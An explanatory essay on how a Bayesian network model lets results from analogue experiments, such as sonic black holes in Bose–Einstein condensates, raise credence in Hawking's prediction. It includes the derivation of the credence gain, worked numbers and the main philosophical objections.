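# Bayesian confirmation from analogue experiments: calculating the credence gain and the assumptions behind it

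## Analogue experiments, Hawking radiation and degrees of belief

In an analogue experiment, researchers experiment on one physical system (the source system) to learn about another (the target system) that is made of different material and that they cannot test. In the best-known case, the source is a flowing fluid and the target is a black hole, and the question is whether measuring sound in the fluid gives reason to believe anything about the black hole.

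Ordinary experiments raise a milder version of the same question. To find out how well the iron in Earth's core conducts heat, geophysicists squeeze a sample of iron between diamonds and heat it with a laser to match the pressure and temperature of a planet's core. Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2019), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, point out that the geophysicists still need a further argument that the sample is a fair guide to the iron in the core. That argument is much harder to make for an analogue experiment, because a fluid and a black hole share some mathematics but no material.

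Dardashti and colleagues are among the few philosophers who use probability theory to calculate how much a positive result in the source should raise confidence in a claim about the target. Readers need a little physics and probability to follow the calculation.

### Hawking's prediction and Unruh's fluid

In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, a black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that nothing can escape, not even light. Its boundary is the event horizon. In *Particle creation by black holes*, Hawking (1975) calculated that quantum effects make a black hole emit particles as a hot body would.

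The calculation is "semi-classical". Hawking used quantum theory for the matter and treated spacetime as a smooth, fixed background on which the matter moves. In quantum field theory, whether a region counts as empty can depend on who is looking, and when. A field that contains no particles for observers long before a star collapses may contain some for observers far away and long after the collapse. Hawking worked out how many. The answer depends on a single property of the hole, its surface gravity κ, which is roughly the force per unit mass that someone far away would have to apply to hold an object still just outside the horizon. In units where the speed of light and Boltzmann's constant equal 1, the average number of particles at energy ω is

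N(ω) = 1 / (e^(ω/T) − 1), with T = ħκ/2π,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. (A correction for particles that the hole's gravity scatters back in comes on top.) This is the spectrum of a body glowing at temperature T, which is why physicists call the radiation thermal. The particles carry energy away, so the hole slowly loses mass and in the end disappears.

The fluid analogue comes from the physicist William Unruh. In a 1972 lecture at Oxford, he asked the audience to imagine a fish screaming as it goes over a waterfall, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Sonic Black Holes Say About Real Ones* (2016). Once the fish passes the point where the water falls faster than sound travels through it, its screams can no longer reach its friends upstream. In 1981, in *Experimental Black-Hole Evaporation?*, Unruh showed that Hawking's argument applies to such a flow. The point where the flow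 becomes faster than sound acts as a horizon for sound waves, and it should emit a thermal spectrum of phonons, the quantum units of sound. Physicists call this system a sonic black hole, or a dumb hole (dumb as in mute).

Thébault (2016), in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?*, sets the two groups of equations side by side. On the gravity side there is a wave equation for a field in curved spacetime. The curvature enters through the metric, an array of numbers at each point that fixes distances and times and therefore the paths open to light. On the fluid side, one starts from the conservation of mass and Newton's second law, for a fluid without viscosity or swirl, adds a small ripple to the flow, and keeps only the terms proportional to the ripple. The ripple is sound, and it turns out to obey a wave equation of the same form, with the flow doing the job of the metric. The likeness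 is easiest to see in the entry of the metric that governs time:

- black hole: −(c² − 2GM/r)
- fluid: −(c_sound² − v²), up to an overall factor

Here c is the speed of light, G is Newton's constant, M is the mass of the black hole, r is the distance from its centre and v is the speed of the flow. In the fluid, v² takes the place of 2GM/r. Each bracket is zero at a horizon, which in the fluid is where v equals the speed of sound. Hawking's temperature formula also applies to the fluid, with the gradient of the flow speed at the horizon replacing the surface gravity.

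The match between a black hole and an analogue flow covers how waves travel on a given background, but not what determines that background. Einstein's equations determine the curvature around a black hole, while pumps, lasers and the laws of fluids determine the flow.

### Why nobody has measured the real thing

A black hole of mass M without spin or charge has a Hawking temperature of T = ħc³/(8πGkM), where k is Boltzmann's constant, so heavier holes are colder. A hole with the mass of the Sun has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ kelvin. The cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, is at 2.7 kelvin, about forty million times higher. Thébault, who rounds the ratio up to a hundred million, compares detecting the hole's radiation to detecting the heat of an ice cube against an exploding nuclear bomb. A hole of this mass also absorbs far more radiation from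 the background than it emits, so it is not shrinking at present.

Very light black holes would be hot, which leaves one possible way to observe Hawking radiation directly. Dense patches in the very early universe may have collapsed into "primordial" black holes, far lighter than any star. Hawking estimated that any such hole with a starting mass below about 10¹⁵ grams would already have evaporated. One that started near that mass would finish evaporating about now, in a burst of very energetic particles. Astronomers have not established that primordial black holes exist.

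As of December 2026, specialists have not accepted any report of Hawking radiation from a black hole. Dokuchaev, Eroshenko and colleagues write in their October 2026 review, *Primordial black holes*, that evaporation "has not been reliably detected to date". In another review with the same main title, Carr, Iovino and colleagues (2026) list as potential evidence gamma-ray bursts in existing catalogues that could come from evaporating black holes.

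The candidate that has drawn most attention is a neutrino of roughly 220 petaelectronvolts, far beyond the energies of any accelerator, which the KM3NeT telescope in the Mediterranean recorded on 13 February 2023. Some physicists proposed that it came from an exploding primordial black hole. According to Perez-Gonzalez (2026), in *Multi-messenger Constraints on a Primordial Black Hole Origin of the KM3-230213A Event*, the black hole would have to have been inside the Solar System to account for the neutrino, between two and fourteen times as far from Earth as the Sun is. At that distance, the gamma-ray observatory HAWC should have detected the final burst, and a second observatory, LHAASO, should have recorded many events in the hours before it. Neither detected these signals, which counts heavily against the idea, at least for the simplest sort of black hole. On 3 December 2026, Farrés,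 in *Una partícula golpeó la Tierra con 100.000 veces la energía del acelerador* (2026), still described the black hole explanation as a proposal.

### The trans-Planckian problem

Most theoretical physicists believe in Hawking radiation, partly because so many different derivations lead to it. But Hawking's own derivation contains an awkward step, and nearly all the others contain a version of the same step.

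Treating spacetime as smooth makes sense only for waves much longer than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Around that scale physicists expect a quantum theory of gravity to replace the smooth picture, but they have not agreed on which theory. Gravity stretches light on its way out from the hole, so a wave that reaches a distant observer started with a shorter wavelength. The later the wave arrives, the closer to the horizon it started, and its original wavelength shrinks exponentially with arrival time. For a hole of the Sun's mass, each further 20 microseconds shortens the original wavelength by another factor of about 2.7. Some ninety such factors take a wave from tens of kilometres, which is typical for radiation this cold, down to the Planck length. So from about two milliseconds after the hole has settled down, everything the observer receives traces back to waves so short that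 Hawking's starting assumptions excluded them.

This is the trans-Planckian problem. It undermines the derivation as a reason for believing the prediction, but the prediction may still be true, since the unknown physics at short distances might leave the outgoing radiation much as Hawking calculated it. Unruh believes the prediction, but has written of "such absurd physical assumptions" in a passage that Dardashti and colleagues quote.

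The same problem arises in the fluid at a larger scale. The equations for sound treat the fluid as continuous, which works only when the waves are much longer than the distance between molecules. If we trace the phonons back to the sonic horizon, their wavelengths drop below that distance. Many experimenters use a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas of atoms so cold that it behaves like one quantum object. In a condensate, the corresponding limit is the healing length, the shortest distance over which the density of the gas can recover from a disturbance.

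In a fluid, though, physicists know that atoms lie below the limit, and they can check whether the radiation appears. Unruh recommended the fluid in 1981 for this reason, as a model of what quantum gravity might do to an evaporating black hole. If the thermal phonons appear, the atoms have not prevented the effect in that fluid. To extend this result to spacetime, one needs a reason to think that the effect is generally insensitive to microscopic detail. Physicists and philosophers call this a universality argument.

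### Credence and Bayes' theorem

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The conditional probability P(H given E) is the probability of a hypothesis H on the supposition that E is true, and by definition it equals P(H and E) divided by P(E). The Bayesian rule for learning is that someone who finds out E, and nothing else, should take the old P(H given E) as the new credence in H. Bayes' theorem gives that number in terms of quantities that are often easier to estimate:

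P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

In Quanta Magazine's *Can Analogies Reveal the Laws of Physics?*, Stephan Hartmann, a philosopher of physics and one of Dardashti's co-authors, compares analogue experiments to an everyday case in which smoking causes both yellow fingers and heart disease. To work through the case with invented numbers, suppose that 20 of every 100 people in a town smoke, and that half of the smokers and 5% of the non-smokers have yellow fingers. Of the 100 people, 10 smokers and 4 non-smokers then have yellow fingers. If you meet someone from the town with yellow fingers, your credence that this person smokes should rise from 0.20 to 10/14, or about 0.71.

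The likelihood ratio gives the same result with less calculation. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false, which here is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so the odds of smoking rise from 1:4 to 10:4.

The ratio measures the strength of the evidence separately from your starting credence, but your final credence depends on both. In a town where only 2% smoke, yellow fingers with the same ratio of 10 would raise your credence that someone smokes from 0.02 to about 0.17. A ratio of 1 leaves your credence unchanged. A credence of exactly 0 or 1 also stays the same, given any evidence that had some chance of turning up.

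Bayesians also use "confirm" in a weaker sense than most people do. Evidence confirms a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable, by any amount. In this sense, the fingers confirm that the person smokes, and they would still do so if the credence had risen only from 0.20 to 0.21.

### Networks and screening off

When there are more than two statements, it helps to draw how they depend on one another in a Bayesian network. Each node stands for a variable, in the simplest case a statement that may be true or false. An arrow from one node (the parent) to another (the child) means that the first directly influences the second. A node without parents needs only a credence, while a child needs a probability for each combination of values its parents can take. The missing arrows matter as much as the drawn ones, because leaving out an arrow assumes that there is no direct influence.

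Hartmann's example has three nodes, with arrows from smoking to yellow fingers and from smoking to heart disease, but none between yellow fingers and heart disease. Suppose 30% of the town's smokers and 10% of its non-smokers develop heart disease. The probability for a random resident is then 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14. For a resident with yellow fingers it is 0.71 × 0.3 + 0.29 × 0.1, or about 0.24. Yellow fingers raise the probability of heart disease because they are evidence of smoking, even though they have no effect on the heart.

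If instead the person has already told you that they smoke, your credence in heart disease is 0.30 whether their fingers turn out to be yellow or clean. Smoking *screens off* yellow fingers from heart disease, so once you know about this common cause, learning about one effect gives you no further evidence about the other. Yellow fingers were evidence of heart disease only while you were unsure whether the person smoked, and even then they raised your credence in heart disease by 0.10, compared with 0.51 for smoking.

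Hartmann's suggestion is that the fluid and the black hole may stand to each other as the fingers do to the heart. Nothing that happens in a laboratory affects a black hole, so if a result there is evidence about black holes at all, it has to be by way of something on which both depend. ("Cause" is a loose word for this. In the model of Dardashti and colleagues the common factor is a general claim about physics.)

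### Steinhauer and Harlow

In August 2016 Jeff Steinhauer, a physicist at the Technion in Israel, reported thermal radiation of phonons from a sonic horizon in a Bose–Einstein condensate. He said in the Technion's announcement, *1st Observation of Hawking Radiation* (2016), that "this confirms Hawking's prediction regarding black hole thermodynamics". Daniel Harlow, who works on quantum gravity, told Quanta Magazine that the experiment was "an amusing feat of engineering" that "won't teach us anything about black holes".

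Harlow was so blunt because Hawking's calculation conflicts with quantum mechanics. If the radiation from a black hole is exactly thermal, it carries no record of what fell in, so that information is lost once the hole has gone. Quantum mechanics does not allow this. Most researchers in quantum gravity therefore think that Hawking's calculation must go wrong somewhere, and the assumption of a smooth horizon is the obvious candidate. On this view, the success of the smooth approximation in a cloud of rubidium atoms is irrelevant. Harlow likens a sonic black hole to a computer simulation that runs the wrong equations. A simulation of the equations of quantum gravity would give the right answer, but nobody yet knows what those equations are.

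The philosopher Eric Winsberg, another of Dardashti's co-authors, thinks that experiments on the atoms do provide some evidence about black holes. Winsberg argued in Nautilus' *Philosophers Debate New 'Sonic Black Hole' Discovery* (2019) that if the modelling assumptions do not lead to errors about the fluid, universality gives physicists good reason to think that they do not lead to errors about black holes either. Winsberg and the other philosophers in that debate conceded that spacetime may have a microscopic structure far stranger than any fluid's, and that this possibility weakens the inference.

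Part of the disagreement is about the word "confirms". Steinhauer's use of it sounds like "settles", and one can reject that and still accept that the experiment confirms Hawking's prediction in the Bayesian sense, perhaps by very little. Harlow's "anything", taken literally, is also a strong claim, because it means that credence in the prediction does not rise at all. If the experiment does provide evidence about its own fluid, this requires either that the fluid and the black hole have no relevant common factor or that one was already certain about that factor. Someone who merely doubts the connection gets a small increase in credence. Its size depends on their initial credences, which vary widely among physicists.

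## Choosing the hypotheses and drawing the network

The size of that increase depends on exactly which statements the credences are about, so the first step is to write the statements down. Dardashti and colleagues begin with three:

- M: the semi-classical model gives an empirically adequate description of the black hole, within a certain range of conditions.
- A: the fluid model gives an empirically adequate description of the laboratory system, within its own range of conditions.
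- E: the experimenters observe the predicted effect, here a thermal spectrum of phonons from the sonic horizon.

A model is empirically adequate if it gets the observable behaviour right, even if it is wrong about other things. The definition of M should also state the range of conditions, because the range affects how believable M is. A physicist who expects the radiation to carry information out of the black hole will reject M if it covers every detail of the spectrum over the hole's whole life, but may well accept M if it covers only the temperature of the radiation from a large hole. Two people may disagree about P(M) because they have different ranges in mind.

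### Why matching equations are not enough

Each model rests on background assumptions about when it applies. For the black hole, these include a curved spacetime that is smooth and that the radiation does not disturb. For the fluid, they include a flat spacetime and a smooth flow that the phonons do not disturb. Dardashti and colleagues first give each set of assumptions its own node:

- X_M → M
- X_A → A → E

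Here X_M is the statement that the background assumptions of the black hole model hold, and X_A is the corresponding statement for the fluid model. No arrow joins the two lines, so although E raises the credence in A and in X_A, P(M given E) = P(M). The experiment therefore does not confirm M, however well the team carried it out.

This is so even though the two models have the same equations. Paul Bartha gives a simpler pair in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). By Ohm's law, the voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant. By Poiseuille's law, the pressure difference along a pipe equals the flow rate times a constant. But Poiseuille's law fails when the flow becomes turbulent, and an electrician who finds that a copper wire obeys Ohm's law learns nothing about whether the water in a pipe is turbulent. In an early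 version of their analysis, *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* (2015), Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues wrote that a match between equations has, on its own, "no inferential force".

The match between the equations is still useful. Experimenters can use it to decide what to measure, because phonons from the sonic horizon correspond to particles from the black hole. It is also a hint that the two systems may have something deeper in common. But the match has no node in the network, and confirmation does not strictly need it. For example, yellow fingers are evidence of heart disease even though the two are not linked by matching equations.

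### The linking assumption

Any two physical systems have some assumptions in common, such as the number of dimensions of space. Dardashti and colleagues leave these out because everyone is already sure of them. If your credence in a shared assumption is 0.999, no experiment can raise it by more than 0.001, and the effect on M will be no larger. The inference needs an assumption that matters to both models and is still in doubt. They propose:

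- X: ultra-high-frequency physics does not significantly affect the Hawking spectrum.

This is the short-wavelength physics behind the trans-Planckian problem. X suits the purpose because that problem arises in both systems. The problem makes X uncertain, but theoretical work that Unruh and Ralf Schützhold published in 2005 gives a reason to take it seriously.

The doubt must also cover the laboratory system. If physicists already had strong independent grounds for thinking that short waves do not affect the phonon spectrum of a condensate, they would expect to observe that spectrum, and the observation would add little support to the general claim.

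In the 2015 version, X stated that an argument linking the two sets of background assumptions "has been established". Phonons in a laboratory are no evidence for that, because it is a claim about the state of the literature. X was later reworded as a claim about physics, so that an experiment can bear on it.

With X in place, and all the other background assumptions folded into M and A, the network becomes:

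**M ← X → A → E**

Four true-or-false statements have 16 possible combinations, so without a network you would need 15 separate numbers to describe your credences (the sixteenth follows, because they add up to 1). The network reduces this to seven, because the probability of any combination is now a product with one factor for each node:

P(X, M, A, E) = P(X) × P(M given X) × P(A given X) × P(E given A)

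The last column of the table gives an illustrative set of values for worked calculations. They are not anyone's considered estimates.

| Input | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| x | P(X) | 0.6 |
| m1 | P(M given X) | 0.9 |
| m0 | P(M given not-X) | 0.3 |
| a1 | P(A given X) | 0.9 |
| a0 | P(A given not-X) | 0.5 |
| e1 | P(E given A) | 0.9 |
| e0 | P(E given not-A) | 0.1 |

Dardashti and colleagues prove that P(M given E) is greater than P(M) if four conditions hold:

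- 0 < x < 1. X is neither certain nor hopeless, so the experiment can still change the credence in it.
- m1 > m0. The black hole model is more likely to be adequate if X is true.
- a1 > a0. So is the fluid model.
- e1 > e0. The predicted effect is more likely to appear if the fluid model is adequate.

E then makes A more probable, which makes X more probable, which makes M more probable. Dardashti and colleagues put x above 1/2 because of the theoretical arguments, but the proof does not require this.

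Linnemann and Wüthrich (2026) point out in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that the same observation lowers the credence in M if exactly one of the differences m1 − m0, a1 − a0 and e1 − e0 is negative, or if all three are. They regard a1 − a0 and e1 − e0 as safely positive for the systems that physicists test, so only the sign of m1 − m0 is left to argue about.

### Which way the arrows point

Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter (2019), in *Confirmation Based on Analogical Inference*, ask why the arrows should run outwards from X. They could instead run through X, as M → X → A or A → X → M, or into it, as M → X ← A.

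Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter reject the straight chains because X stands for something the two systems share. The choice between a chain and an outward fork affects only what the network means, since the arithmetic is the same for both.

If the arrows pointed into X instead of out of it, the fluid would be irrelevant to the black hole while X was in doubt, and could become relevant only once physicists had settled X. Suppose, for example, that a lamp comes on only if two fair coins land the same way up. Seeing one coin doesn't help you guess the other until you learn that the lamp is on, and then you can work out how the other landed. The argument needs the fluid to be relevant while X is in doubt and irrelevant once X is settled. Outward arrows allow this because settling X then screens off the fluid from the black hole.

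Beebe and Poellinger (2017), in *Bayesian Confirmation from Analog Models*, raise a different worry. Analogy is symmetric, in that the fluid and the black hole are like each other, and one-way arrows may seem to misrepresent this. But M and A have equivalent positions in the fork, so evidence for M from a real black hole would raise the credence in A, just as E raises the credence in M. In practice the support goes only from A to M, because only the fluid is in a laboratory.

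### When X fails to screen off

The four conditions are easy to meet, and meeting them is not enough unless X also screens off M from A. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter give the conjunction "M and A are both true" as an example of an X that fails to do this. If this X is false, at least one of the models is inadequate. Learning that A is true would then show that M is false, so A still bears on M even when the truth value of X is known.

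This can cause a large error, as an example with two fair coin tosses shows. Let M be "the first coin lands heads", let A be "the second coin lands heads", and let E be a perfectly reliable report of heads on the second coin. If X is "both land heads", then x is 1/4, m1 and a1 are 1, and m0 and a0 are 1/3, so all four conditions hold. With these numbers, the network raises the probability of heads on the first coin from 1/2 to 2/3 after heads on the second, although it should stay at 1/2 because the tosses are independent.

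The X of Dardashti and colleagues can fall into this trap. Suppose we read it as the claim that high-frequency physics does not affect the spectrum in any system. Then not-X means that at least one system is an exception, and if not-X is true, learning that the fluid is not an exception should make us suspect the black hole slightly more. To avoid this, we have to read X as the claim that high-frequency physics makes little difference for a reason common to all these systems. If there is no such reason, physicists have to judge each system separately, and learning about the fluid should not change our credence about the black hole in either direction.

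Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter also require X to include every relevant feature that the two systems share. If both models depended on two shared features, F and G, then X would need four values: both, F only, G only and neither. If X covered only F, someone who already knew about F could still learn about G from the fluid, and so learn more about the black hole. A true-or-false X is therefore enough only if no second shared assumption is seriously in doubt.

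X may leave out the assumption that the waves do not disturb the background they travel on. Each model makes its own version of this assumption, and Dardashti and colleagues treat the two versions as separate. A physicist who thinks that the success of one is some reason to expect the success of the other should include the assumption in X. The calculated gain will be too small if X leaves out a shared feature that favours both models, and too large if the missing feature favours one model but counts against the other.

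Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter suggest finding a suitable X by working back from a stable correlation between two systems. If neither system affects the other, something they share should explain the correlation. This may work for their main example, in which doctors test an antiviral drug on rats before giving it to people, since there is plenty of evidence about how both species respond to drugs. It doesn't help with Hawking radiation, because nobody has observed any from a black hole. There is no correlation to explain, so the case for X has to come from theory.

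Drawing the network therefore involves a substantial claim, as Bartha shows in *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* (2022) with another game of coins. Someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they put a coin biased towards heads into each of two boxes, labelled M and A. If it lands tails, they use two coins biased towards tails instead. They take box M out of the room, toss the coin from box A, and get heads. This is evidence that the coin in box M also favours heads. If the biased coins land on their favoured side 80% of the time, the credence in that hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

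In this example, X is the statement that the first toss landed heads. The example doesn't require anyone to believe X in advance, but it does require the belief that a single toss decided the contents of both boxes. Bartha concludes that the network for the black hole case also has an assumption built into it, namely that the two systems are alike in the relevant way. Because of this assumption, an argument that requires only a middling credence in X is less modest than it sounds.

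A partial answer is to build doubt about the set-up into the numbers. Suppose you think it equally likely that one toss decided both boxes or that box M had its own toss. Then m1 falls from 1 to 0.75, m0 rises from 0 to 0.25, and your credence rises only to 0.65. The network can therefore represent someone who is unsure of the connection, but that person still has to justify the remaining gap between m1 and m0.

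### Would everything confirm everything?

Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter's most serious objection is that the model makes confirmation far too easy. Physicists are confident, but not certain, that the Big Bang happened, and it is a common cause of everything that has happened since. X can therefore be the statement that it happened, and the two systems can be any two, such as the immune systems of rats and the rings of Saturn. A hypothesis about either is presumably at least a little more probable if there was a Big Bang. All four conditions then hold, so in the model a successful drug trial on rats confirms a hypothesis about Saturn's rings. The problem does not depend on common causes, since almost any two real systems share some structural features.

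The objection is slightly overstated, because a shared factor can favour one hypothesis and count against the other, and then evidence for the first lowers the credence in the second. But a model that makes almost everything relevant to almost everything else is hardly better.

The natural reply is to calculate the size of the effect. Suppose your credence in the Big Bang is 0.99, and that the rat result and the hypothesis about Saturn are each 0.01 more probable if the Big Bang happened than if it didn't (for the rat result, 0.50 rather than 0.49). The rat result then raises your credence in the Big Bang from 0.99 to about 0.9902. Your credence in the hypothesis about Saturn rises by only a hundredth of that increase, or about 0.000002, which is too small for any scientist to notice.

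Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter accept that gains like this may be negligible, but point out that someone who treats confirmation as purely a matter of yes or no can't dismiss them for that reason. On such an account, a gain of two in a million counts as confirmation just as a gain of 0.2 does. This is a problem for the theorem of Dardashti and colleagues, which establishes only that the gain is above zero. In that sense, phonons in a condensate confirm Hawking's prediction just as rats confirm a hypothesis about Saturn. Anyone who wants to claim that the phonons provide stronger confirmation has to supply and defend the seven numbers.

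Linnemann and Wüthrich hold that even a large gain is not confirmation unless scientists have good reason to trust the inputs. For readers who find even tiny gains across systems unacceptable, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter offer a rule under which only evidence from a system can confirm a hypothesis about that system.

### Checking that the evidence is new

The last check on the set-up is whether you have already taken E into account. If you have, it cannot raise your credence again.

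Bartha used this point against the idea that analogies confirm hypotheses. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that there might be life on other planets because, like Earth, they orbit the Sun and rotate, and several have moons. Reid's readers already knew these facts (E), so E was part of their background knowledge (K). P(H given E and K) is therefore the same as P(H given K), and E does not confirm the hypothesis H. Adding a rule that lets people raise their credences when they notice a good analogy does not solve the problem. Bartha cites the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's argument that anyone who follows such a rule will accept as fair a set of bets that is sure to lose money. In Bartha's view, a good analogy shows that a hypothesis is plausible, meaning that it deserves a high enough prior probability to be worth testing.

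The philosopher Mary Hesse thought that the analogies that confirm are the "material" ones, in which the two systems share an actual property as well as a mathematical form. *Confirmation by analogy* (Nappo 2022) defends her view in Bayesian terms.

Dardashti and colleagues reply that neither position settles the matter for analogue experiments. They think Hesse's condition is too strict to cover a sonic black hole, which shares equations with a real one but no physical property of the required kind. They also think Bartha's objection does not apply, because it concerns comparisons between things already known, whereas analogue experiments produce new data. Bartha accepts this second point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but the first is more disputed. Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, argue that analogue experiments are ordinary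 arguments from material analogy and confirm in whatever way such arguments do.

The dispute affects how to fill in the network. Physicists have known since 1981 that the two sets of equations match and have had Unruh and Schützhold's calculations since 2005, so both belong in the prior credences x, m1 and m0. Only the result of the experiment belongs in E. *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (Nappo and Cangiotti, 2023) makes a similar distinction in pure mathematics, where an analogy with a more familiar field can inform a mathematician's prior credence in a conjecture even without new evidence.

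Anyone who chooses a value for x today has probably heard of Steinhauer's 2016 result. If that result is part of the reason they chose 0.6 and not 0.5, updating on it accidentally counts it twice. To avoid this, they can try to reconstruct what they would have believed before 2016, which involves a good deal of guesswork, or they can keep today's value and use it only to update on an experiment whose result they do not yet know.

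## Calculating the gain from one experiment

Dardashti and colleagues prove that E confirms M whenever 0 < x < 1, m1 > m0, a1 > a0 and e1 > e0 (Theorem 1). Their proof also gives the size of the gain.

Nappo and Cangiotti doubt that Unruh and Schützhold's calculations justify an x above 1/2. The calculations show that the radiation survives if the physics at very high frequencies meets certain conditions, and nobody knows whether those conditions hold near a black hole. Someone who shares this doubt can set x at 0.2 and still use the theorem.

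### Deriving the formula

The derivation takes only the product rule for the network and some school algebra. We start with the probability of seeing the effect if X is true. The fluid model is then adequate with probability a1, in which case the effect appears with probability e1. Otherwise the effect appears with probability e0. So

α = P(E given X) = a1·e1 + (1 − a1)·e0

and, by the same reasoning for the case where X is false,

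β = P(E given not-X) = a0·e1 + (1 − a0)·e0.

Weighting the two cases by the credence in X gives the overall probability of the effect, and the starting credence in M is a weighted average of the same kind:

P(E) = xα + (1 − x)β

P(M) = x·m1 + (1 − x)·m0

The next line relies on screening off. Once we fix whether X is true, M and E are independent, so we can multiply their probabilities within each case:

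P(M and E) = x·m1·α + (1 − x)·m0·β

Dividing this by P(E) gives the new credence in M. The gain Δ is the new credence minus the old one, which over a common denominator is

Δ = [x·m1·α + (1 − x)·m0·β − (x·m1 + (1 − x)·m0)(xα + (1 − x)β)] / P(E).

If we multiply out the brackets, the terms in the numerator combine so that each has a factor of x(1 − x). For example, x·m1·α and −x²·m1·α make x(1 − x)·m1·α. Taking that factor out leaves m1·α − m1·β − m0·α + m0·β, which is (m1 − m0)(α − β). And α − β is itself a product, (a1 − a0)(e1 − e0), as you can check by subtracting the second line of the derivation from the first. The result is

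Δ = x(1 − x)(m1 − m0)(a1 − a0)(e1 − e0) / [xα + (1 − x)β].

This proves the theorem. The denominator is the probability of E, which is positive. The product x(1 − x) is positive for any x strictly between 0 and 1, so the proof does not use the value 1/2. The remaining conditions make the three bracketed differences positive. If any of them is zero, the gain is zero, however large the others are.

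### How far X moves and how much X matters

The formula is hard to take in at a glance because it has seven inputs. There is a shorter version. By Bayes' theorem, P(X given E) = xα / P(E). Since E bears on M only through X, the new credence in M is the same weighted average as before with the new credence in X as the weight:

P(M given E) = P(X given E)·m1 + [1 − P(X given E)]·m0

Subtracting P(M) leaves

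Δ = (m1 − m0) × [P(X given E) − x].

The first factor is the link strength, which is how much X matters to the claim about the black hole. The second is how far the experiment moves the credence in X. Experts on cold atoms can work out the second factor without knowing anything about gravity. The link strength has to be judged by people who work on gravity, and no laboratory result changes it. Since the link strength cannot be more than 1, the credence in M never moves further than the credence in X.

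The gain in credence in M can be much smaller than the gain in X. Suppose a physicist with doubts like Harlow's thinks the black hole model is probably wrong for reasons unrelated to X, and sets m1 at 0.2 and m0 at 0.1. An experiment that raises this physicist's credence in X by 0.11 raises their credence in M by only 0.011.

In general, E can support X and X can support M without E supporting M. Roche and Shogenji, in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*, give the example of academic philosophers. Learning that someone is an academic philosopher makes it more likely that they have a doctorate, and having a doctorate makes it more likely that someone is well paid. But it doesn't follow that academic philosophers are likely to be well paid, because knowing their job still affects the probability of good pay once you know about the doctorate. Shogenji showed in 2003 that support carries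 over when the middle statement screens off the two ends from each other. Theorem 1 applies this result twice, first from E through A to X and then from E through X to M.

The conclusion requires only that E does not count against M once we know whether X is true, which is a weaker condition than exact screening off. Nappo and Cangiotti build their own account of confirmation on this weaker condition. In the short formula, it means that the true values of P(M given E and X) and P(M given E and not-X) are at least m1 and m0, so the calculated Δ is a minimum. If E does count against M when X is true or when X is false, as in the two-coin example, the formula can overstate the gain or get its sign wrong.

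### The worked example

With the illustrative inputs from the table above, the calculation runs:

- α = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82
- β = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50
- P(E) = 0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.692
- P(X given E) = 0.492 / 0.692 = 0.711
- P(M) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66
- P(M given E) = 0.711 × 0.9 + 0.289 × 0.3 = 0.727

The gain is 0.067. The short formula (0.6 × 0.111) and the long one (0.04608 / 0.692) both also give 0.067.

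Anyone who distrusts the algebra can count cases instead. Imagine 10,000 situations that match the inputs:

| | All cases | Effect seen | Effect seen and M true | Effect not seen | Effect not seen and M true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X true | 6,000 | 4,920 | 4,428 | 1,080 | 972 |
| X false | 4,000 | 2,000 | 600 | 2,000 | 600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,920 | 5,028 | 3,080 | 1,572 |

M is true in 6,600 of the 10,000 cases. The experimenters see the effect in 6,920 cases, and M is true in 5,028 of those, or 72.7%.

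The gain may look small for an experiment that, with these numbers, strongly supports the adequacy of the fluid model (A). The effect is nine times as likely if the model is adequate as if it is not, so seeing it raises the credence in A from 0.74 to 0.96. But the model has an even chance of being adequate if X is false (a0 = 0.5), so a physicist who rejects X would not be surprised by the effect. The credence in X therefore rises by only 0.11, and the link strength of 0.6 reduces the gain further.

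### If the effect does not appear

Suppose the team looks for thermal phonons and doesn't find them. The probability of this is 1 − α = 0.18 if X is true and 1 − β = 0.50 if X is false, so P(not-E) is 0.308. The credence in X falls from 0.60 to 0.108 / 0.308, or 0.351. The credence in M falls from 0.66 to 0.510, and this drop of 0.150 is more than twice the gain from a success.

Success raises your credence in M less than failure would lower it because success was the expected outcome. Your credence before the experiment must equal the average of the two possible credences after it, weighted by their probabilities. (If the average were higher, you would already expect to become more confident, and you should be more confident now.) Here 0.692 × 0.727 + 0.308 × 0.510 = 0.66. The rise and the fall, each multiplied by its probability, must therefore be equal in size. Both products come to 0.046,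 which is the numerator of the long formula.

It follows that nobody can count a success in favour of Hawking's prediction and treat a failure as irrelevant to it. A physicist who would attribute a failure entirely to something odd about that particular fluid, with no consequences for black holes, cannot claim the credence gain from a success. The model does allow a physicist to attribute a failure mostly to the fluid, since the failure lowers the credence in A from 0.74 to 0.24, a much larger fall than the one in M.

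Not-E means that the team ran the experiment properly and did not observe the effect. If the laser breaks halfway through, the team has learned neither E nor not-E. Setting e1 = 0.9 allows a one-in-ten chance that the experiment misses the effect even when the fluid model is adequate.

Linnemann and Wüthrich's rule about negative differences also covers a failed experiment. Replacing E with not-E changes e1 − e0 from 0.8 to −0.8. One of the three differences is then negative, so Δ is negative.

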